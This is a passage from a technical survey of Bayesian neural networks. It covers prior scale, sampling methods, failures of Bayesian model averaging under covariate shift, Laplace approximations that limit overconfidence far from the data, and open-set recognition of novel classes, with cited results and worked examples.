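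They suggest that this robustness may arise because large weights produce extreme class scores, so a wide prior favours confident networks. Once the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, widening the prior further hardly changes them. Individual networks may then be overconfident, but their average can still be well calibrated if they make different mistakes. For some test images, some sampled networks gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0.

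Marek and colleagues also found that the prior's scale had little influence, though in their experiment the posterior was underconfident. Networks drawn from a wider prior were more confident on average, but after training on CIFAR-10 at T = 1, confidence stayed low at every prior scale. Lowering the temperature raised confidence to as much as 99%, even when networks drawn from the prior gave the ten classes nearly equal probabilities.

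These experiments measured performance or confidence on the kinds of images and reviews the networks had learned. They support the claim that users can predict well on familiar data without carefully tuning the prior's scale, but they don't show whether the same is true for novel classes. Silvestro and Andermann's networks, for example, were equally accurate on known influenza subtypes under different priors but differed in how well they rejected novel ones.

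Izmailov and colleagues also found that, for most weights, the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's. The data had barely narrowed those weights individually, so their spread still depended on the chosen prior scale. Some of this spread may cancel out between weights or have no effect on any prediction. But if an unfamiliar input depends on weights that familiar inputs do not use, the prior's scale will affect the uncertainty on that input without changing test accuracy. A direct test would repeat the CIFAR-100 and house-number comparisons at each prior scale.

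### The case for sampling in 2026

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at this scale is a research tool, and Izmailov and colleagues call it impractical for most uses. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that newer samplers need much less computation. These methods first train several networks as usual, then run a Markov chain from each in parallel. Many use small batches of data and skip the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and Rügamer accept the small bias this causes, because strict correction in high dimensions rejects most proposals and leaves too few useful samples. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training but used to take 10 or 100 times longer.

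The cited results come from several groups. The "log score" is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and higher is better.

| Network | Sampled weights | Measure | Alternative | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Same network | 11.2 million | Log score | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, ten ImageNet classes | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
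| Same network | 22 million | Log score | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide image network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log score | −0.56 (averaged weights) | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Out-of-distribution AUROC | 0.80 (one trained model) | 0.95 |

(The "averaged weights" come from different points in a single training run.)

The image results show that sampling is feasible for networks of moderate size and can improve the predicted probabilities even when accuracy barely changes. Sampling made Llama 3 much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but slightly worsened its loss on English text, from 4.20 to 4.40. The table's only detection test used this model and compared sampling with a single trained model, so it does not show that sampling detects unfamiliar inputs better than an ensemble would.

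Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for such networks with a realistic amount of computation. They argue that sampling still approximates the posterior better than rival methods do, and they regard the simple normal prior as reasonable because networks that use it predict well. Prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as running one ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They want researchers to compress large collections of samples into smaller ones. If the compression preserves only the predictions on familiar data, it could discard networks that would have disagreed about a novel class.

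## Weights the training data never test

The near-exact Bayesian average beat the MAP solution on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On heavily pixelated versions that people could still recognize easily, it scored 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP solution. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced such failures to weights that the training images carry no information about.

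### Pixels that are always black

In the standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so their brightness is always zero. A fully connected network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights on the corner pixels have no effect on its predictions for the training images.

Izmailov and colleagues state a lemma about inputs that are zero in every training example. If the prior makes a weight on such an input independent of all the other weights, that weight's posterior distribution is the same as its prior.

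The proof takes two steps. Since w always multiplies zero, the likelihood depends only on r, so p(D | w, r) = p(D | r). Bayes' rule then gives

p(w, r | D) = [p(D | r) × p(r) / p(D)] × p(w) = p(r | D) × p(w)

The prior for w comes through unchanged, however many digits the network has learned from. There is no posterior contraction for this weight.

Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has random corner weights. These weights have no effect while the corners are black, but noise can brighten those pixels. The researchers gave the weights in their digit networks a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose 100 corner pixels feed into a hidden unit, and noise gives each one a brightness with a standard deviation of 3. Their total contribution, which was exactly zero throughout training, then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1² × 3²) = 3. The researchers also prove,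 under some technical conditions, that if such a pixel is bright enough, the class a sampled network predicts no longer depends on the digit.

The MAP solution avoids this because the prior p(w) on an unused weight w is a separate factor in the posterior. Maximizing the posterior therefore sets w to the peak of its prior, which is zero for the usual normal prior. In ordinary training, weight decay pushes the unused weights towards zero. Networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, because their weights started close to zero and the unused ones stayed there. Larger starting weights made them less robust to most kinds of corruption. A deep ensemble also avoids the problem, since each member is close to a MAP solution.

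### Pixels that always change together

A designer could simply delete inputs that are always zero. But the same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness x in every training image. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

The data give information about the sum of the two weights but not about their difference. If the weights have independent normal priors with equal variances, their difference keeps its prior distribution. This follows from the lemma if we replace the two pixels with their sum and difference as inputs, because the difference between the pixels is always zero in the training data.

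Now suppose noise changes the two pixels to x + d and x − d. Their contribution changes by d(w₁ − w₂), which is random in each sampled network. The MAP solution sets w₁ equal to w₂, so its prediction stays the same.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this account by finding the directions in which the training digits vary most and least. Along directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights closely followed the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation damaged the Bayesian average but not the MAP solution. Adding noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

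A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every patch of an image, so none of its first-layer weights belongs to a particular corner. It matters instead whether the pixels within patches obey a linear relation. Bayesian convolutional networks performed well on digits shifted sideways, which preserves such relations, but random noise breaks the relations. When the researchers trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian ones scored almost 20 points lower than the MAP solution.

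Very small training sets have the same effect, because many relations hold by chance when there are only a few images. With 50 training digits, a Bayesian network reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP solution 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they reached 90.3% and 90.2%. Raina and Schmah's Bayesian networks already outperformed ordinary ones at 500 digits, though with a different prior and a cruder approximation.

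Mean-field inference partly avoids this problem. When the data determine only w₁ + w₂, it greatly understates the variance of w₁ − w₂. That is a fault if the model needs to express uncertainty about the difference, but here it limits the random contribution the difference makes to predictions. When a pixel is always black in the training data, mean-field inference can match the exact posterior for that pixel's weights, so it does not reduce the problem. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network trained on digits.

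| Method | Ordinary digits | Random noise | Motion blur | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% |

Approximate averaging can therefore help under shifts where a more exact method fails. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, found such benefits outside image recognition. They trained networks to identify sleep stages from recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted recordings across nine approximate methods, and the methods that combined separately trained networks did best.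 Most of the nine methods start from a MAP solution, where weights the data do not determine tend to be small.

### A prior built from the training images

Izmailov and colleagues tried priors with other shapes, including Laplace and Student-t, but none matched the MAP solution across all the corruptions. Cold posteriors helped with noise but made little difference on average.

They then designed a prior that uses the training images, though not their labels. It gives the first-layer weights a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

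αΣ + εI

The weights have prior covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a very small number. If the training images have variance s² in some direction, the weights have prior variance αs² + ε in that direction. If two pixels are always equal, their difference has zero variance, so the difference between their weights, w₁ − w₂, stays close to zero in every sampled network.

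On CIFAR-10, this prior made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles. It also raised the accuracy of a convolutional network trained on digits from 32.7% to 58.3% under random noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

The new prior did not help that network much with fog or changed brightness, which alter the average brightness of the image. Adding c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, and the new prior does not keep that sum small. A second prior, which does keep it small, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with random noise.

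The first prior can also hurt performance. In one test, ten pixels perfectly indicated the label during training but not in use. A fully connected network scored 87.0% with this prior, compared with 90.8% with the normal prior and 88.7% for the MAP solution. This prior allows the largest weights in the directions where the training images vary most, which here included the misleading pixels.

This prior assumes that directions with little variation don't matter. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that an older proposal, Zellner's g-prior, instead allows larger weights in those directions. They suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative inputs have very different scales, while the newer prior suits images.

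Wang and Aitchison's own remedy, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted test images and adjusts their features at each layer so that the means and covariances match those of the training data. It leaves the posterior and the sampled weights unchanged, so they could reuse the earlier study's networks, which had taken a lot of computation to sample. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose by 24.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 12.4% for an ensemble, after which the two performed about equally well. But the method needs a batch of similarly corrupted images, which a user may not have.

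### More data or different data

Labelled digits with noisy corners would determine the corner weights, but more clean digits never would. Young's example isolates this difference using two locations, X = 0 and X = 1. All the training data come from X = 0, and the label at X = 1 is a hidden fair bit, J. The uncertainty at X = 1 therefore stays at ln 2 until someone observes a label there. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because knowing J would remove it.

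Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more data can remove. All the uncertainty at X = 1 is epistemic according to the standard measure, mutual information, but none of it fits the definition if "more data" means more from the same source. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more of the same data would remove, and a mechanism-reducible part, which only data collected in another way would remove.

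In the noisy version of the example, the label at X = 1 equals J 90% of the time. One observation there reduces the epistemic uncertainty from 0.368 to 0.146 nats on average, and ten reduce it to at most 0.006.

Extra data can increase the epistemic part. Suppose J and the label are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows whether they are equal. Learning J would not help predict the label before the sensor reading, but would determine it afterwards. The reading therefore raises the epistemic part from zero to ln 2, while the total uncertainty stays at ln 2. Young proves that when the training source carries no information about J, more data from that source never reduces the expected epistemic uncertainty. In one Gaussian process example, this uncertainty rose slightly with every increase in sample size.

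A system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples in the usual way may therefore use up its whole budget without learning what it needs. Calibration tests would not expose the problem. In the two-location example, a prediction of one half at X = 1 is well calibrated and is the best available from the training data.

In a plot of uncertainty against sample size, a clear fall in the epistemic part shows that the usual data are helping. A flat curve doesn't show that they are useless, because they may be helping too slowly to notice.

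### Weight uncertainty that affects no prediction

Weights can also remain uncertain when the network's function is completely known. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and more units than the task requires. Suppose the correct function needs one unit with input and output weights of 2. For a positive input x, this unit contributes 2 × 2x = 4x.

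Two units can share this work. If one has both weights equal to 1 and the other has both equal to √3, they contribute x + 3x = 4x. The squared weights add up to 8 in both versions, so the normal prior has the same density at each. Any other division between the two units works equally well if each unit's input and output weights shrink by the same factor. No observation can show which division is right. In a network with a single input, the first unit's share has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 even in the limit of infinite data.

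In Rügamer's experiments, the uncertainty about the weights stayed almost constant as the sample grew from 64 to 16,384 observations, while the uncertainty about the function shrank. This may help explain why the Markov chains on CIFAR-10 had much more similar predictions than weights. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that the posterior distributions of individual middle-layer weights closely matched their normal priors. Therefore, a weight that looks as uncertain as it did before training does not show that any prediction is uncertain.

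This leftover uncertainty can still cause errors in methods that work directly with weights. Rügamer tested a method that trains a network on one task and then protects the important weights while the network learns a second. Interchangeable units made the method overestimate the weights' importance about sevenfold, and correcting for this reduced the error on the second task.

### When the extra spread is useful

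The weights on a digit network's corner pixels affect predictions only when those pixels are lit. Whether the resulting spread in predictions is useful depends partly on the model. In linear regression with a zero-mean prior, the contributions of the undetermined weights average to zero. Moving an input outside the range of the training data therefore widens the uncertainty without changing the average prediction, so the user gets a warning without losing accuracy.

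ReLU units break this symmetry. A unit whose input is −1 outputs zero. Adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to that input raises the unit's average output to 0.76, because the unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Later layers then receive signals unlike any they received in training, and averaging over networks does not restore the original prediction.

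It also matters whether the correct answer depends on the untested input. In Young's example, the label at X = 1 depends on the hidden bit, so a prediction of one half is justified, but the correct label of a noisy 7 does not depend on its corner pixels. Clean training images are equally consistent with corner pixels that affect the label and corner pixels that don't. People know that specks in a corner leave a 7 unchanged, but the independent normal prior does not include that knowledge.

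Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not be vague about an image that is still easy to recognize. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest impulse noise or pixelation, the Bayesian average was both less accurate and worse calibrated than the MAP solution.

The spread can be more useful for detecting unfamiliar images than for labelling them. The sampled networks that did so badly on corrupted photographs still detected unfamiliar collections slightly better than an ensemble did. Wang and Aitchison repeated the comparison and found a wider gap, with an AUROC on house numbers of 0.874 for the sampled networks and 0.788 for the ensemble. This could help a system that refers doubtful images to a person, but a system that must label every image would do better with an ensemble.

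A prior that suppresses the untested weights could therefore remove a useful warning. Suppose a new symbol looks like a 7 with a small mark in the corner. With independent normal priors, the sampled networks may disagree about it. With the prior based on the training images' covariance, the mark has almost no effect, and the networks will probably all classify the symbol as a 7. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) instead let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. To prepare the model for such inputs, they simulate a range of plausible shifts by drawing small samples from the training set. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift, but the simulated shifts can only recombine training examples.

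## The Laplace approximation far from the data and with more data

Uncertainty about the untested weights did harm in the digit networks when noise lit up a few pixels. But uncertainty about the weights can help on inputs very far from all the training data, because it keeps a network from becoming ever more confident. The Laplace approximation, which takes little compute, captures enough of this uncertainty to guarantee a limit on confidence, but the limit can get close to 100% as familiar data accumulate.

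### Confidence that grows with distance

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this when an input is multiplied by a growing number δ. The input moves away from the origin in a straight line and eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. From then on, the gap between the two highest class scores grows in proportion to δ, and softmax turns this gap into a probability that approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes.

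If the gap between the scores in a two-class network is 2δ, confidence is 88% at δ = 1, 99.8% at δ = 3, and within about two parts in a billion of 100% at δ = 10. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the scores by 5 only makes the network reach the same confidence five times as far out. In radial basis function networks, however, all the scores approach zero far from the data, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

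The theorem applies to measurements without an upper limit, but Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move indefinitely far from the data.

Averaging several networks is only a partial remedy. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) showed in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, the entropy and mutual information of a ReLU ensemble or a dropout average approach fixed values as a single feature grows without limit, instead of continuing to rise. Each member typically ends up assigning all the probability to one class. If seven of ten members predict class A and three predict class B, the ensemble's confidence in A approaches 70%, but if all ten predict A, it approaches 100%. In a small experiment, an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members largely avoided the wide areas of constant certainty.

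### A normal distribution around the trained network

The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centred on the MAP solution, where its negative log density has the same curvature as −ln p(w | D). With a single weight, the variance is one divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, and its inverse is the covariance matrix Σ.

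The curvature has one part from the prior and one from the data. For a normal prior with variance σ₀², the variance of the weights along any principal direction of the data's curvature is

variance = 1 / (1/σ₀² + h)

where h is the curvature of the data's negative log-likelihood in that direction. It is a sum over the training examples, so it can only grow as data accumulate.

The Hessian of a whole network is too large to handle exactly, so many practitioners treat only the last layer as uncertain and keep a single value for every earlier weight. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features, φ(x), and the last layer is an ordinary linear classifier on those features. The method needs no retraining. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), predicting the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with this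 method, 1.2 seconds with the plain network and 151 seconds with a Laplace approximation over all layers.

### Why confidence stays below a limit

Consider two classes and a single score f = w·φ(x), which a sigmoid function turns into a probability, sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If the last-layer weights have a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score also has a normal distribution, with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The prediction is the average of sigmoid(f) over that distribution. No exact formula exists, but the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative normal curve, for which the average is known. The result is the same correction that SNGP uses:

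p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Far from the data, the input stays in one linear region, so the features grow in proportion to distance, φ ≈ δu for some fixed vector u. The mean is then about aδ, with a = μ·u, and the variance about bδ², with b = uᵀΣu. Taking a as positive and substituting gives

aδ / √(1 + πbδ²/8) → a / √(πb/8)

The distance cancels because the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to δ. Confidence therefore approaches sigmoid(a/√(πb/8)), which is below 1 whenever b is positive. Kristiadi and colleagues use this to bound the limiting confidence in every direction. Since a is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖ and b is at least λ‖u‖², where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction, it is at most sigmoid(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)).

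The table shows the confidence for a = 2.

| Distance δ | Plain network | Laplace, b = 4 | Laplace, b = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.879 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.824 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.999996 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.831 | 0.9999999 |

Once the data's curvature outweighs the prior's, a hundred times as much data would reduce b from 4 to 0.04. The theorem still holds in the last column, since 0.9999999 is less than 1, but the limit no longer protects against overconfidence.

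### Scaled noise and real photographs

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on ordinary photographs from unfamiliar collections and on noise images with every pixel multiplied by 2,000, which puts them far outside the range of real images. The networks had 10 or 100 classes, a case the theorem does not cover. The figures are AUROC values.

| Known images | Unfamiliar inputs | Plain network | Last-layer Laplace |
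|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | Scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.972 |

On scaled noise, the improvement for CIFAR-10 was large. The digit network was an exception, and its mean confidence on the noise was 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all its layers raised the AUROC to 0.97. On real photographs, the AUROC rose by only 0.01 or 0.02, because these images are too close to the data for the theorem to matter much.

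These results also depended on the prior variance σ₀². A larger value lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Tuning σ₀² only on familiar validation data would ignore distant inputs, so the researchers chose a value that gave good predictions on validation images and high entropy on unscaled noise. In a separate test with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, mean confidence on ordinary images fell from 96% to 76%.

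### Bringing the limit down to one half

Confidence levels off above one half because the variance grows only with the square of distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of distance. This process corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units, regularly spaced and pointing away from the data, so more become active as an input moves outwards. The corrected score shrinks like 1/√δ, and confidence approaches one half for two classes or 1/K for K classes.

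The extra units have almost no effect near the training data, so the data provide almost no information about them. The researchers therefore leave the Gaussian process at its prior and add its variance to the trained network's. Collecting more data similar to the training data does not reduce this added variance.

Confidence can approach one half slowly. If the variance in the last column of the table were 0.04δ² + 0.01δ³, confidence would still be 99.96% at δ = 10. It would fall to 73% at δ = 1,000 and 53% at δ = 100,000. To get an effect at realistic distances, the researchers also apply the process to the network's internal features. This cut the digit network's average false positive rate over five unfamiliar collections from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, the rate barely changed (29.8% to 29.6%) until they also tuned the process on artificial noise images, which lowered it to 24.2%.

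### More familiar data, worse detection

Li and colleagues used the last-layer Laplace approximation to argue against epistemic uncertainty as a detector of novel classes. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images of these three classes, the posterior contracted and detection got worse. With the most data, the approximation performed about as badly as the MAP solution.

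They see this as a symptom of a general problem. They argue that with unlimited data from the familiar classes, the posterior would collapse onto one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish. Novel inputs could still appear, so epistemic uncertainty does not measure novelty. The posterior contracts because the data better determine how to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, which doesn't affect whether the next image shows one of them.

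Uncertainty about an input's label is different from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the familiar data, and either can be high while the other is low. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify ImageNet photographs of several objects. Even a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet had high label uncertainty on these photographs, which is reasonable because a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor.

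The opposite happened on the "striped" images from a collection of textures, where every uncertainty score tested did about as badly as guessing. The networks were often confident, perhaps because stripes help to identify some ImageNet classes, such as zebras. In a smaller test, a network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

Such errors were common in networks of every size. ImageNet-OOD is a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. When the highest class probability was used as the score, the false positive rate, meaning the share of these photographs accepted as belonging to a known class, ranged from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest.

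A test on language is less convincing. Li and colleagues took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. A score threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pairs also accepted about 95% of the caption pairs, so the score was no better than guessing. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels, and a model that classifies its pairs correctly need not be uncertain about them. The result therefore shows that the score missed a change of source, but not that it would miss a novel class.

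### What has to be true for the warning to disappear

The argument about unlimited data depends on familiar data eventually determining every weight that matters for a novel input. A small example shows when they do. Suppose a two-class model has two features and a prior variance of 1 for each last-layer weight. In familiar inputs, the first feature is 1 or −1, and its fitted weight is 4. The second feature is irrelevant to the label, so its fitted weight is 0. A novel input has a first feature of 1 and a second feature of 3.

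Each training example adds p(1 − p) times the square of a feature to the curvature for that feature's weight. With a score of 4, p is 0.982 and p(1 − p) is 0.018. The table gives the model's confidence on the novel input when the second feature is always zero in the training data and when it varies slightly around zero.

| Training examples | Second feature always zero | Second feature varies, standard deviation 0.1 |
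|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| 10,000 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| 100,000 | 0.867 | 0.975 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.867 | 0.981 |

On a typical familiar input, confidence stays between 0.981 and 0.982. But if the second feature never varies in training, its weight keeps its prior distribution, and the warning remains with any amount of data. The same effect harmed the digit networks with black corner pixels. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the general point that epistemic uncertainty vanishes on familiar inputs as data accumulate but can remain large wherever the training data do not constrain the model.

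The last column, however, supports Li and colleagues. With enough data, even slight variation in the second feature determines its weight, and after a million examples the novel input looks almost as familiar as any other. Yet its second feature is 30 standard deviations from the training average, which would be obvious to anyone who looked at the features directly. The model has correctly learned that this feature does not affect the choice between its two classes, so its predictions do not reflect the evidence that the input belongs to neither.

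The warning can persist as a limited dataset grows. Confident predictions slow the posterior's contraction because p(1 − p) is small for them. An example with p = 0.99 adds only about a twenty-fifth as much curvature as one with p = 0.5 and the same features. A method could therefore give useful warnings with 1,000 examples even if it would fail with a million.

A wider prior does little to delay the contraction. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, the variance of the second weight after 100,000 examples would be 0.057 instead of 0.054. The analyst could instead count the whole dataset as only 1,000 examples, which would preserve the warning in this case. But that departs from Bayes' rule, and the analyst cannot tell from familiar data how small the number should be. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel is a more principled solution because familiar observations have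 almost no effect on its variance at distant inputs. It still needs features that place novel inputs far from familiar ones.

Li and colleagues also kept the features fixed while they added data. Normally, the earlier layers also train on the added data, and better features can outweigh the contraction of the posterior. In Raina and Schmah's digit experiments, for example, Bayesian detection improved as the training set grew.

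A posterior over the last layer also cannot correct feature collapse. Li and colleagues found nearly complete collapse in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance between features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To see how much information larger networks retain, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel images, using features of both. With the largest network's features, the classifier reached an AUROC of just under 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD. Those features retained most of the information needed to detect novel images, but the ones that worked best for one set of novel images worked poorly for others, so nobody could select them in advance.

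### Responses to the argument

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls its findings complementary, but shows that some poor results come from faulty tests. One benchmark included a training class among the supposedly unfamiliar ones, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, cite Li and colleagues with approval and reach a similar conclusion about ensembles. They took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images. Part of the reason may be that disagreement among M equally weighted networks can contribute at most ln M to the entropy,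 or 1.61 nats for five networks, however strange the input. Adding networks raises this limit, and *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that detection improved as the number of networks grew. A higher limit doesn't help, however, when all the networks confidently give the same wrong label.

Aldomà and colleagues recommend modelling the distribution of the inputs, p(x), as well as the labels, so that an unlikely input counts as a separate source of uncertainty. Li and colleagues had already objected that even a perfect model of p(x) can be a suboptimal detector of novel inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although an input of 2 is far more likely to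 be novel. Using this density to detect novel inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking inputs from low to high gives 0.921. Choosing the better ranking requires knowing on which side the novel inputs lie, which cannot be learned from familiar data. Li and colleagues also tested adding a class for unfamiliar inputs and training on outliers, and found that both depend heavily on which examples the designer supplies.

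Hofman and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as a standard test of epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that an input from an unseen source is the prototypical case of ignorance. But in the two-feature example, a method that computed the posterior correctly would do badly on that test, because the posterior implies a nearly certain prediction after a million examples.

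## Classifiers that reserve probability for new classes

A classifier whose only classes are airplanes, dogs and trucks can compute its posterior correctly and still assign nearly all the probability to one of them when given a photograph of a fox. The direct remedy is to add the hypothesis that an input belongs to none of the listed classes. Like the catch-all among scientific theories, this hypothesis needs a prior and a likelihood, which here is the probability of an image's features if its class is new. Systems that include it differ mainly in how they obtain these two quantities.

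### Open-set recognition

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. It introduced open space risk, the risk of giving a known label to an input far from all the training examples. The definition does not specify how to measure distance or in which space.

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, measures distance in the space of a network's class scores. For each class, it stores the average score vector of the correctly classified training images and fits a curve to the largest distances from that average. If a new image's score vector lies beyond the usual extremes for its top classes, OpenMax lowers those classes' scores and moves the difference to an "unknown" class. On ImageNet, OpenMax rejected images from unknown classes better than a threshold on softmax probabilities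 did.

The method relies on the pattern of scores across classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, and an unrelated image with a high hammerhead score usually lacks the rest of this pattern. But a shark of an unlisted species may produce almost the same pattern, so Bendale and Boult also reject uncertain predictions.

### A worked example with one feature

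OpenMax describes only the known classes, whereas a fully Bayesian version also describes what a new class would look like. Suppose a network reduces each image to a single number. Two known classes have 50 examples each, centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The model assumes that class centres follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. Since the centre of a new class is unknown, the number for an image from that class has a variance of 25 + 1 = 26.

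The Chinese restaurant process with concentration a supplies the prior. After 100 examples, the next one belongs to a new class with probability a/(100 + a) and to each known class with probability 50/(100 + a). Writing N(x; m, v) for the normal density with mean m and variance v, Bayes' rule gives

P(new | x) = a N(x; 0, 26) / [a N(x; 0, 26) + 50 N(x; −2, 1) + 50 N(x; 2, 1)]

At x = 10, a classifier limited to the two known classes favours the second by about 2 × 10¹⁷ to one. The input is extremely improbable under both classes, but this classifier only compares them with each other. With a = 1, the open classifier favours "new" over the second class by about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ to one.

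At x = 0, halfway between the known classes, the answer depends on the prior. The classifier flags an input when it gives "new" a probability above one half, and the last two columns show how many inputs it would flag.

| Concentration a | P(new) at x = 0 | Flagged, new class centred at 0 | Flagged, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 59% | 42% | 13% |

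(The new class in the third column also has a standard deviation of 1.)

An input at 0 is only two standard deviations from either known centre, so a new class centred there goes unnoticed unless the user accepts many false alarms. A concentration of 100 is also hard to defend, because it implies about 70 classes among the first 100 examples, and only two occurred. But if a designer deliberately collected 50 examples of each class, the counts are little evidence of how often new classes will appear in use.

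The model can learn a new class from one example. If someone labels the input at 10 as the first member of a third class, the model estimates that class's centre at 9.6. With a = 1, an input at 9 then has a 94% probability of belonging to the third class and a 6% probability of belonging to another new class.

### New classes of photographs

Willes, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Embeddings for Few-Shot Open World Recognition*, built a recogniser of this kind with 64 features. They used a version of the restaurant process with a second parameter, a discount d, which takes d from the count of every class seen and adds it to the weight of "new". After k examples from N classes,

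P(new class) = (a + dN) / (k + a)

With a = 1 and d = 0.5, after a hundred examples from ten classes, the probability that the next example belongs to a new class is 5.9%, compared with 1.0% without the discount. The discount makes a new class more probable when more classes have already appeared.

The researchers fixed d at 0.5 and learned the other parameter together with the network and the prior on class centres. They trained on thousands of simulated tasks in which they treated some training classes as unknown. Their prior for novelty therefore comes from these withheld classes and relies on future new classes resembling them.

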